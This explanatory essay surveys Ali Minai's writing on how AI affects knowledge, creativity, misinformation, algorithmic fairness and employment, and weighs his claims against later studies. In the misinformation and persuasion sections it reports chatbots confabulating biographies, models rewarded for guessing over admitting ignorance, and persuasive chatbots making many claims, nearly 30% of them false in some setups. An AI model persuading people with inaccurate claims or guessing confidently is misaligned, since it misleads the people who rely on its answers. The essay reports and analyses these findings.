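# Ali Minai's 3 Quarks Daily essays on the social and cultural effects of AI

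## Minai's view of knowledge and creativity before ChatGPT

Ali Minai is a professor at the University of Cincinnati who works on artificial intelligence and computational neuroscience, the study of brains through mathematical and computer models. He has long been interested in complex systems, and in 2006 he edited *Complex Engineered Systems* with Dan Braha and Yaneer Bar-Yam. His essays for general readers appear in 3 Quarks Daily, an online magazine that S. Abbas Raza founded in 2004. The magazine links to writing on science, philosophy, politics and the arts, and runs original columns on Mondays.

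Minai's essays on what AI does to society and culture include:

- *Google It! The Internet and the Nature of Knowing*, from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, on what internet search does to human knowledge and creativity.
- *Thinking Through the Risks of AI*, of 3 April 2023, on how systems like ChatGPT work and what dangers they bring.
- A classification of AI risks from late 2023, which separates risks inherent in AI's nature from those that come from how people build, use, misuse or perceive it. He calls the latter operational risks.

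### Embodied intelligence and complex adaptive systems

Minai holds that intelligence belongs to embodied animals that learn from experience. A crow or a child has a body to look after, and it learns by acting, finding out what happened, and doing something different next time. On this view, a program trained only on text about the world lacks something that more text will not supply. This conclusion depends heavily on his definition of intelligence, though. Someone who defines intelligence by what a system can do, such as solve an unfamiliar problem, may reach the opposite conclusion about the same program, and no experiment can determine which definition to use.

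He also regards large AI systems as complex adaptive systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts that keep changing their behaviour, so that nobody can fully predict them. An airliner also has many parts, but engineers specify each one and how it joins the next, and they can calculate what a wing will do under load before anyone flies it. In a neural network, training sets the individual connections instead of an engineer, and the makers learn what the system can do largely by trying it out. The "keep changing" part of the definition fits a chatbot loosely, because its connection strengths normally stay fixed between updates. The changing system is the chatbot together with its users and the company that retrains it.

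### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to continue a given text one word or part of a word at a time. Minai explained the process in his April 2023 essay, in a passage that New Savanna's *Ali Minai* (2023) reproduces. Given "It was the best of times; it was the", the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, draws one (probably "worst"), adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because it draws at random from those probabilities, the same question can get a different answer each time.

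Minai objects that this description, which makes ChatGPT sound like a phone's autocomplete, leaves out everything that happens between reading the input and drawing the next word. ChatGPT looked back over several thousand words and had learned which of them to attend to, and how much, at each point. The version based on GPT-3 had more than 175 billion connections and applied this adaptive attention in at least 96 places. By the time it produced each word, the network had implicitly worked out grammar, references and dependencies across the whole text. Minai finds it remarkable that generating one word at a time yields prose as complex as a person's, and he considers this more interesting than ChatGPT's errors.

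Minai also rejects the phrase "stochastic parrot". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, introduced it to describe a system that strings together bits of language by probability, without reference to meaning. The 96 rounds of attention are evidence against the picture of a machine that repeats stock phrases. But they do not obviously answer Bender's complaint that nothing ties the words to the world or to any intention to communicate. Minai himself insists on the importance of bodies and experience, which puts him closer to Bender than his rejection of the phrase suggests.

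### *Google It!* and epistemic outsourcing

In *Google It!*, Minai worried about search engines. The optimistic view of search was already familiar. Marissa Mayer, then an executive at Google, wrote that the internet had "relegated memorization of rote facts to mental exercise or enjoyment" and put resourcefulness and critical thinking in its place. Edge's *I Google, Therefore I Know?* counters her view by questioning whether a person who can google something understands it, and draws on the writer Nicholas Carr's distinction between knowing and meaning. Minai's own objection concerns where new ideas come from.

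In Minai's account, new ideas come from recombining what a mind already holds. Unrelated memories combine, and occasionally the result is worth keeping. This can only happen to things held in the same mind. Knowledge left online is inert in the sense that it stays there until someone looks it up, and that person already knows roughly what to look for. Minai calls leaving factual knowledge to devices and search engines, instead of remembering it, "epistemic outsourcing". He concludes that the more people do this, the less they have in memory to recombine.

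A person who forgets half of 1,000 facts loses three quarters of the possible pairs of them, which fall from 499,500 to 124,750 (the arithmetic is not Minai's). But nearly all of those pairs are worthless. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, reflecting on his own discoveries, held in *Science and Method* (1908) that invention consists in not making the useless combinations. If he was right, the judgement to pick out the few good ones is scarce, and it probably comes more from knowing one subject very well than from remembering many facts.

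Minai's example is a mathematician who relies on GPS. She doesn't learn street names and has more time for mathematics, but according to the recombination theory, nobody can tell beforehand which knowledge will matter. A person who finds her own way around a city builds a mental map, including unexpected places where two routes join, and the shape of that map might one day help her with a problem about networks or surfaces. With GPS she reaches the same address without forming the map, and she won't know about any ideas she missed as a result.

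Poincaré's best-known story can support either side. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, he saw that the transformations he had used to define a class of functions were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He already knew both halves of the idea, as the theory requires, but he was thinking about something else when he connected them.

The premise about navigation has some support. In *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers and found worse spatial memory in those who had used GPS more over their lives. Thirteen of them were retested three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the interim showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. The follow-up sample was very small, and the study did not test mathematical ability.

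Minai anticipates the objection that books also store knowledge outside the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a king was already warning that writing would make people forgetful. The recombination theory can still distinguish books from online search, because reading a book takes hours and leaves a good deal in memory, while a search gives the reader a single fact that can then be forgotten. But this is a difference of degree, since people have always used almanacs without memorizing them, and many read long articles online. The argument therefore counts against looking things up in any medium.

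In Minai's theory, understanding forms from facts. This answers another objection he considers, that losing bare facts doesn't matter because understanding is what counts. Someone who remembers that Newton published the *Principia* in 1687 and that the Glorious Revolution began the following year may start to wonder about the England that produced both. If they remembered neither, they could look up either date but would have no particular reason to look up the two together.

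The objection that wider access to information inspires people is harder to answer. People online come across far more than a local library could have shown them, and whatever they remember adds to the knowledge they can draw on. Minai can reply, correctly, that inspiration still depends on knowledge already in the mind, but this does not settle whether people end up remembering more or less overall. They may remember less of what they can look up, but they also encounter more that is worth remembering, and the theory does not estimate the size of either effect.

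### Ideas as accidental false memories

Minai suggests that new ideas are accidental false memories. Remembering an event means rebuilding it from pieces. Sometimes the pieces come from different sources, which makes the memory inaccurate but also produces a new thought.

A standard model from his own field shows how this could happen. In the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, a memory is a pattern of N units, each set to +1 or −1. The strength of the connection between units i and j depends on how often the two agree across the stored memories:

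w_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

where ξ_i^μ is the value of unit i in memory μ. Start the network from a damaged copy of a memory and it settles back into the original. But it can also settle into patterns that nobody stored. Take three memories and let each unit adopt whichever value two or more of them share: provided the network is not overloaded, that blend is stable too. Physicists call such blends spurious states and mostly want to be rid of them. In these terms, Minai's suggestion is that a few are worth keeping.

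This is speculative, as he partly admits, though evidence does link memory and invention. In *Patients with Hippocampal Amnesia Cannot Imagine New Experiences*, Demis Hassabis and colleagues (2007) asked five people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region essential to memory, to picture scenes such as lying on a beach. Four of the five produced only disconnected fragments. In *Can False Memories Prime Problem Solutions?*, Mark Howe and colleagues (2010) tested something closer to Minai's idea. They had people study lists of related words ("bed", "rest", "tired") that tend to produce a false memory of an absent word ("sleep"), then gave them word puzzles. People solved more puzzles, and faster, when the answer was a word they had falsely remembered.

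Solving a puzzle with one right answer is very different from developing a new theory or writing a novel, and neither result shows that ideas in general arise by accident. There is also evidence that knowing a lot can make some problems harder to solve. In *Expertise as Mental Set*, Jennifer Wiley (1998) gave baseball experts and novices puzzles that ask for a word to go with three others. Some included a word like "plate", which makes a baseball fan think of "home", but had a different answer. The experts did worse on those because their knowledge kept bringing the same combination to mind.

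### What experiments show about search and memory

The best-known evidence that people remember less when they expect to look things up is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. They ran four experiments on groups of 28 to 60 students.

In the first experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words like "Google" and "Yahoo" than those of other brand names, and the researchers inferred that not knowing an answer makes people think of searching for it. The second experiment matters most to Minai's case. Students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected erasure recalled more, but telling students to remember the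 statements made no reliable difference. The third experiment varied what students believed about saving and tested recognition. In the last, the computer assigned each statement to one of six folders. Students remembered the folder for about half the items and the statement for about a quarter.

The results have held up unevenly. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals and found the original effect in 13. The colour-naming experiment failed to replicate, even with a sample several times larger than the original. Guido Hesselmann (2020) repeated it and also found no conclusive evidence for the effect. The saving effect has held up better, but Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021), in *Saved Information Is Remembered Less Well than Deleted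 Information, If the Saving Process Is Perceived as Reliable*, found it only when people had reason to trust that the computer would save the information.

That condition fits Minai's argument, because people do trust Google to be there tomorrow. The experiments support the claim that people are less likely to remember what they can look up, though only for trivia and over a few minutes. None of them measured creativity, so his further claim that people will have fewer ideas rests on his theory.

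People may also fail to notice what they have stopped knowing. In The New York Times' *Don't Fear the Cybermind*, Wegner wrote that with a phone in reach he felt he knew everything on the internet, though he was aware that he didn't. Cardiff University's *What is Google Doing to Us?* compares this feeling to that of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman in Seneca's letters who bought slaves to memorise poetry and took the credit for their recitals. When a hanger-on advised him to take up wrestling, Sabinus protested that he was ill, and the man pointed out how many healthy slaves he had.

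### The case for external memory

Andy Clark and David Chalmers would object to the premise that knowledge outside the head is inert. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. They argue that he already believed the museum was there before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. That may be right about belief, but it helps less with creativity, because two entries in a notebook can't combine into a new idea while Otto is thinking about something else.

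The optimists have firmer evidence from experiments. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, Storm and Sean Stone (2015) had people study a list of words in one computer file and then a second list in another. People remembered more of the second list when they could save the first file before opening the second. The benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file held very little. Letting go of the first list helped people remember the second, which is the kind of benefit the GPS user hopes for. Minai's argument covers what people stop remembering but leaves out this gain.

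A more direct test of how people generate ideas partly supported Minai's view. In 2025, Daniel Oppenheimer and Mark Patterson of Carnegie Mellon University reported on an experiment in which people listed uses for a shield or an umbrella, some of them with internet search. Those who searched tended to give the same answers, often in the same order, so when the researchers pooled the lists, groups without search had more distinct ideas. However, this loss of variety across a group is little evidence of whether any one person had less stored in memory.

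Language models weaken the premise that knowledge stored outside the mind is inert, which search never did. In 2023, Minai described the input to ChatGPT as being "dissected, modulated, squeezed, recombined and analyzed" as it passes through the network. The same connections store what the model learned in training, and one piece of that knowledge can affect another without anyone asking for the two to be combined. By Minai's own theory, a web page lacks this interaction. A person who leaves writing and reasoning to such a system, which he later called cognitive outsourcing, may see many new combinations of ideas, but those combinations will have formed outside that person's head.

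## ChatGPT, misinformation and misplaced trust

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Minai published *Love and Loathing in the Time of ChatGPT*. Its main claim is that fluent grammar has no essential link to truth. A sentence with the wrong birthplace for someone is as grammatical as one with the right birthplace, and a language model produces both by choosing likely words. Users therefore cannot tell whether a statement is factual or made up.

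### The biography test

Minai tested ChatGPT by asking it for three biographies: his own, one of William Balder, a professor he had made up, and one of "Grimus Caterwaul". For Balder, the only right answer was that ChatGPT knew of no such person. The third name is odd enough that it might have made a careful reader suspicious. ChatGPT's responses included false details, and Minai concluded that readers can't tell fact from confabulation, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, by the writing alone.

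One false biography is enough to show that ChatGPT could invent one, but three prompts are too few to show how often it did. Even if all three answers had been wrong, a system that gets 37% of such questions wrong would produce that result about one time in 20. Minai also chose names likely to cause errors, and the same prompts might have produced different answers on a second attempt. At the time, ChatGPT could not search the web before answering, as many assistants now do.

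Language models have particular trouble with biographies of little-known people. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it has to have seen each one, and many appear only once in the training text. They argue that if a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model should get at least a fifth of them wrong after its first stage of training.

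Kalai and colleagues also blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They suggest telling the model to answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects a score of

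p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake costs three points, and a model that is only half sure does better to admit ignorance.

This qualifies Minai's claim without overturning it. Grammatical text can still be false, but fluency and truth are loosely connected, since factual information already helps a model predict text and developers can train it to be truthful more often. As answers become more reliable, the remaining errors may be harder to catch, because someone who has had 50 good answers has little reason to check the next one.

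### How accurate AI assistants are about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test than Minai's. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, but not all of these problems were false statements. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20% of answers, the figure closest to Minai's complaint.

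Serious sourcing problems were more common, at 31%. A user who doubts an answer would normally check its source, but the attribution was often missing, misleading or wrong. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results because assistants compete with them for audiences, but they applied the same criteria across 14 languages and reported some improvement since an earlier BBC round. The assistants they tested are now more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to the error rate in December 2026. The results show that the problem Minai described persisted for at least two years after the early ChatGPT and was not limited to strange questions about invented professors.

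### The feedback loop and micro-plagiarism

Minai also predicted that such errors would spread through search engines. An institution would publish a mistake in text written by a language model, and search engines would index the page. People who searched for the subject would then find the mistake presented as fact under the institution's name, and some might repeat it on their own pages.

AI-generated errors were already being published. In January 2023 the technology site CNET had to correct 41 of 77 articles that it had produced with AI. ChatGPT also claimed that no African country begins with the letter K, although Kenya does. A website posted the exchange, and by August Google was displaying the claim at the top of its results.

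The loop can also begin with a false byline. In November 2026, the news site Billy Penn investigated possible AI-run news sites and reported that at least three journalists at centraljersey.com had stories on their author pages that they did not write. Checking the byline, usually a sensible precaution, would mislead a reader in this case. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) lists the investigation among the day's reading.

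In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) saw no clear way for the errors of well-intentioned users to become a significant risk to society. They expected publishers to control how their staff used AI, though they acknowledged that some might fail to. CNET's case supports both the expectation and the caveat, since it published errors and then corrected them. No one has measured how many such errors go uncorrected, so although the loop exists, its size is unknown.

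AI search summaries can now introduce errors without a careless publisher, because the search company's own model can misstate a correct page. Ken MacVey described a false AI search summary in October 2026. This is one anecdote, with the same limits as Minai's biographies, but it concerns a tool that people encounter without choosing to use a chatbot.

Minai worries about "micro-plagiarism", in which a model's text may draw a little from a great many writers, but too little from any one of them to trace. A victim of ordinary plagiarism can compare the two passages, but micro-plagiarism need not produce a matching passage, and an author whose work shaped the text would never find out.

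Whether this is plagiarism is debatable, because human writers also absorb phrasing from everything they read and can't list the sources. "Untraceable" is also a little too strong. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in a model's output that match its training text word for word. It works because the institute publishes the model's training data, which most large companies don't do, and it misses borrowed ideas that the model has reworded.

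### Deliberate misinformation and the virus analogy

In *Thinking Through the Risks of AI*, Minai turned from accidents to deliberate deception. He discussed an article that Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had published in The New York Times on 24 March 2023, two days after an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. They argued that language underlies law, religion, money and politics, so a machine that masters language can manipulate all of them. They described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, and said humanity had lost. The AI behind social media feeds only chose which human-made posts to show, while the new systems could also write posts, but they held that choosing alone had been enough to increase polarisation.

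Minai thinks a language model lacks the intelligence of an embodied animal, but he argues that unintelligent AI could still do great damage by exploiting how people think. He compares it to a virus, which has no understanding or desires but can bring a society to a halt by exploiting how its hosts work.

Minai's virus analogy shows that danger doesn't depend on intelligence, but it is a weaker guide to how misinformation spreads. A virus makes its host copy it, while a false story spreads only if people choose to read it and pass it on. Simon, Altay and Mercier focus on this choice. They argue that misinformation was already easy to produce and plentiful before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. Most of the audience was a small group of very active people, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, who went looking for it. More supply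 would not create more demand, they argue, because these people could already find plenty.

They give a similar answer to the fear that AI would make falsehoods more convincing. Since people see far more reliable news than misinformation, they calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for the harm to outweigh the benefit. They also expect personalized messages to have little effect, because targeted political advertising has small effects and getting a message to people costs more than writing it. They limit the argument mostly to wealthy democracies with competitive media, where the evidence comes from.

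### Persuasion by conversation

A large experiment on political persuasion has since supported part of this case and weakened another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. They measured people's agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and compared them with a control group that no model had tried to persuade.

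An average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained a month later. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, so Simon, Altay and Mercier were right to expect little from personalisation. But they also thought persuasion was difficult, and a shift of about nine points after nine minutes of conversation makes it look easier than they supposed.

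Offering facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. Models that researchers told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than that basic instruction. Across the experiments, people's opinions moved further when the model made more checkable claims, but the conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce more false ones. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were wrong.

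This is close to what Minai feared, except that the falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. People apparently respond to the quantity of relevant-sounding facts and can't check them as fast as they arrive. A liar gains little over an honest advocate who has as much to say, but the liar's listeners still leave with false beliefs.

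The participants in these studies were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold a long, fact-heavy political conversation with a chatbot outside a survey, and in a real campaign the other side would be arguing too. However, a persuasive chatbot does not require a large commercial model. The researchers raised the effect of a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. The small model then matched or beat a much larger commercial one.

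### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The 2024 US election did not bring the large number of effective fakes that had been expected. PolitiFact concluded that AI had no outsized role in spreading misinformation that year and that bad actors still mostly relied on older tricks, such as misrepresented images. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, likewise found that traditional influences had a greater effect than AI on that year's elections.

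Campaigns used far more AI-generated advertising in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in 2024. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that by 11 October 2026 the project had counted 220 videos made at least partly with AI and $137 million spent on them. Deck gives a final figure of $187 million, with 90% of the ads from Republican-affiliated groups.

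The totals are rough and could be too low or too high. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers looked for disclaimers, press reports and visible signs of AI, so they certainly missed some ads. But an ad counts even if its only AI content is a stock shot of a handshake, and campaigns would presumably have spent most of the money on advertising anyway. The sums are better evidence of how widely campaigns adopted AI than of how often they deceived anyone.

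Some ads were meant to mislead. In March, according to Reuters (2026), the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a realistic AI-generated video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, reading aloud posts he had written years before. Talarico had never filmed the video, which had an "AI-generated" label in small type in a corner. His opponent Ken Paxton went further, with an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered a made-up monologue about God and gender.

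Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, takes the results as a failure for the technique, and Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning how to use it. His victory doesn't show that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows what his margin would have been without them, but it is evidence against the idea that a realistic fake is enough to defeat a candidate.

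More than 70% of the AI videos that Wesleyan had found by October carried no disclosure, but better labels might not have helped much. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* tested a misleading AI-written article in two experiments with 1,223 people. The article influenced readers' reasoning whether they believed a person or an AI had written it. A warning beforehand made readers trust AI-generated information less in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas correcting its specific claims afterwards did.

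That finding suggests a different danger, that people become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to believe nothing. Chatbots offer limited help. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even material they had made themselves.

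The claim that fears are overblown has held up well for elections in rich democracies, but less well for everyday questions. The argument from demand depends on misinformation reaching mainly those who seek it out. Someone who asks an assistant about the news wants the truth, but may get an invented detail anyway. According to a Reuters Institute survey cited by the EBU, 7% of people who followed news online in 2025 got some of it from AI assistants, as did 15% of those under 25. Deliberate deceivers have also found ways to reach people who aren't looking for propaganda. Ahmed reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, some of which published them.

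### The illusion of objectivity

Minai also describes misplaced trust in machines' decisions about people, which he calls the "illusion of objectivity". A computer has no grudges and applies the same procedure to everyone, so its decisions can seem fair even when they are inhumane. But consistency is only part of fairness. A system can apply the same bad rule to everyone or repeat the prejudices in the records it learned from, and it cannot feel that a particular result is cruel.

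Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how this can happen even without a neural network. From 2015, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and was then out of work for six appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they truthfully reported no income. The system then demanded repayment. The government did not abandon this unlawful method until 2019, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

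There is also experimental evidence of the illusion. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that people were less outraged by sex discrimination in hiring when an algorithm was responsible, even though the women lost the same job either way. People were less outraged because they were less inclined to think that prejudice had motivated the discrimination.

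People do not always defer to machines, however. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In England in August 2020, an algorithm that replaced cancelled school exams lowered about 39% of the grades teachers had proposed. Students protested, and the government dropped the results within days. The students had all received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' predictions. Robodebt's letters, by contrast, went to people one at a time, and each recipient had to work out alone whether the computer was wrong.

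## Work, corporate power and regulation

The open letter of March 2023 was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), though Minai misnames the nonprofit. Its eventual 31,810 signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause did not cover all AI research, or the use of systems already on the market.

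Minai did not sign, because he didn't think a pause would work. Companies and countries were racing to build these systems, and whoever stopped alone would fall behind. The signatories had seen this problem, so they asked for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all the key actors. But in 2023 no inspector had the right to check an American laboratory's computers, let alone a Chinese one's. Seven weeks after the letter, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Minai was right about this pause, but the failure of a voluntary request is weak evidence about what a law or treaty could do.

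### Jobs and the argument from history

The signatories also asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" Minai answers that automation has destroyed many kinds of work in the past but has also created jobs that nobody foresaw. *New Frontiers* (Autor et al., 2024) estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940.

Minai makes an exception for machines that do science and engineering. A new industry normally needs people to invent the product, design it and work out why it fails. If machines can do this work too, the industry can grow without employing many people.

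The exception is wider than it looks, because Minai also expects computers to do most mental tasks better than people. If he is right, the historical pattern is much weaker support. Tractors could plough but couldn't keep accounts, so people who left the farms still had plenty of work that no machine did. A machine that beats people at most mental tasks would presumably beat them at most new ones too, so AI could keep creating unforeseen jobs and do those jobs itself.

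Economists usually reply with the argument from comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes economic sense to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. This is a reason to expect that some jobs will remain, but they may pay very little. If an AI system can do an hour's bookkeeping for ten cents, an employer has no reason to pay a person much more than that for the same work. Minai's optimism depends on there being plenty of work that people do better than AI, or that customers want a person to do.

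Physical work might be safer from AI, which would fit Minai's view that intelligence belongs to embodied animals. But driverless taxis have spread further than he expected. Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). They still have trouble with unusual situations, and that month California barred them from freeways after several entered a section closed for construction.

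In late 2023 Minai added creative work to his account of the jobs at risk and considered how the effects would differ between rich and poor countries. Creative workers can lose income without being dismissed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. It also cites a stock-image marketplace where the new supply crowded out existing sellers.

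There is much less evidence about poor countries. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from a Stanford economics institute, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The weaker entrepreneurs earned less than those who worked without it, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their businesses. Some of the new jobs go to poor countries, but they can be bad ones. TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyans earning less than two dollars an hour had labelled violent and abusive text to help make ChatGPT safer.

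### Employment since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence of losses comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and sorted their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. The shortfall against keeping pace is therefore

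1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Firms mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing the ones they had. The declines were in occupations where people use AI more to do tasks than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice. If so, this is a problem for employers too, since their future experienced workers can only come from today's beginners.

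In the US Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), Orr, Tucker and Warren rated each degree subject's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates used to take. Among new graduates in the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. They compared them with recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't actively searching didn't change the conclusion. The two results can be reconciled, because unemployment is a poor measure of what graduates lose when they take lower-paid work outside their field. A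 computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop earns less and is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation, but she isn't unemployed.

It is less clear that AI caused the decline in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers that date the start of the decline to this period. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such influences, the losses became notable only in 2024. That timing fits the AI explanation better, since models were much more capable by then. But the gap they found shrinks when they account for education, and they don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

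Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but that changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI. If AI were behind the pattern, one would expect it to be stronger at firms that did. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI heavily was no different from elsewhere.

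Unforeseen jobs are even harder to count because, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out, these studies cover occupations that exist today. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon published in August 2026. About 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% had found one that did not exist before AI, such as data labelling. These percentages represent only about 38 and 75 people, and the count of lost jobs leaves out graduates who were never hired. The evidence so far does not contradict Minai's expectation of new work, but none of it tests what happens once computers do most mental tasks better than people.

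### Programmers' output

Programming is the best place to look for an early answer because AI has changed it more than most work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Output here means merged pull requests, which are changes to a program that colleagues have accepted. It rose about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice, and the company nearly reached the target in the tenth month. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat.

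The company was unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on what developers could spend, so this is probably near the upper end of what firms could expect at the time. The extra code also doubled the number of changes each reviewer had to handle, and more and more reviewers approved code without comment.

Demirer and colleagues examined more than 100,000 developers and found that much of the gain disappeared on the way to the customer. The most advanced AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and released software by 30%. People published more new apps, yet total use of new apps did not increase. Their explanation is a human bottleneck. In their model, AI's output A and human effort H combine at each stage. With equal weights, which are a simplification here, the formula is

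Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Set A and H to 1, so that Y is also 1, and then let A grow without limit. Y rises only to the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Unlimited free code would increase that stage's output by 26% if people put in no more effort than before.

This supports the argument from history, because a bottleneck in the human part of the work keeps people employed. But it lasts only as long as machines can't do that part. At He and colleagues' company, automated review was covering more than human review within months of the order to double output.

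### Machines that do mathematics

The exception Minai made for science now has a real example in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

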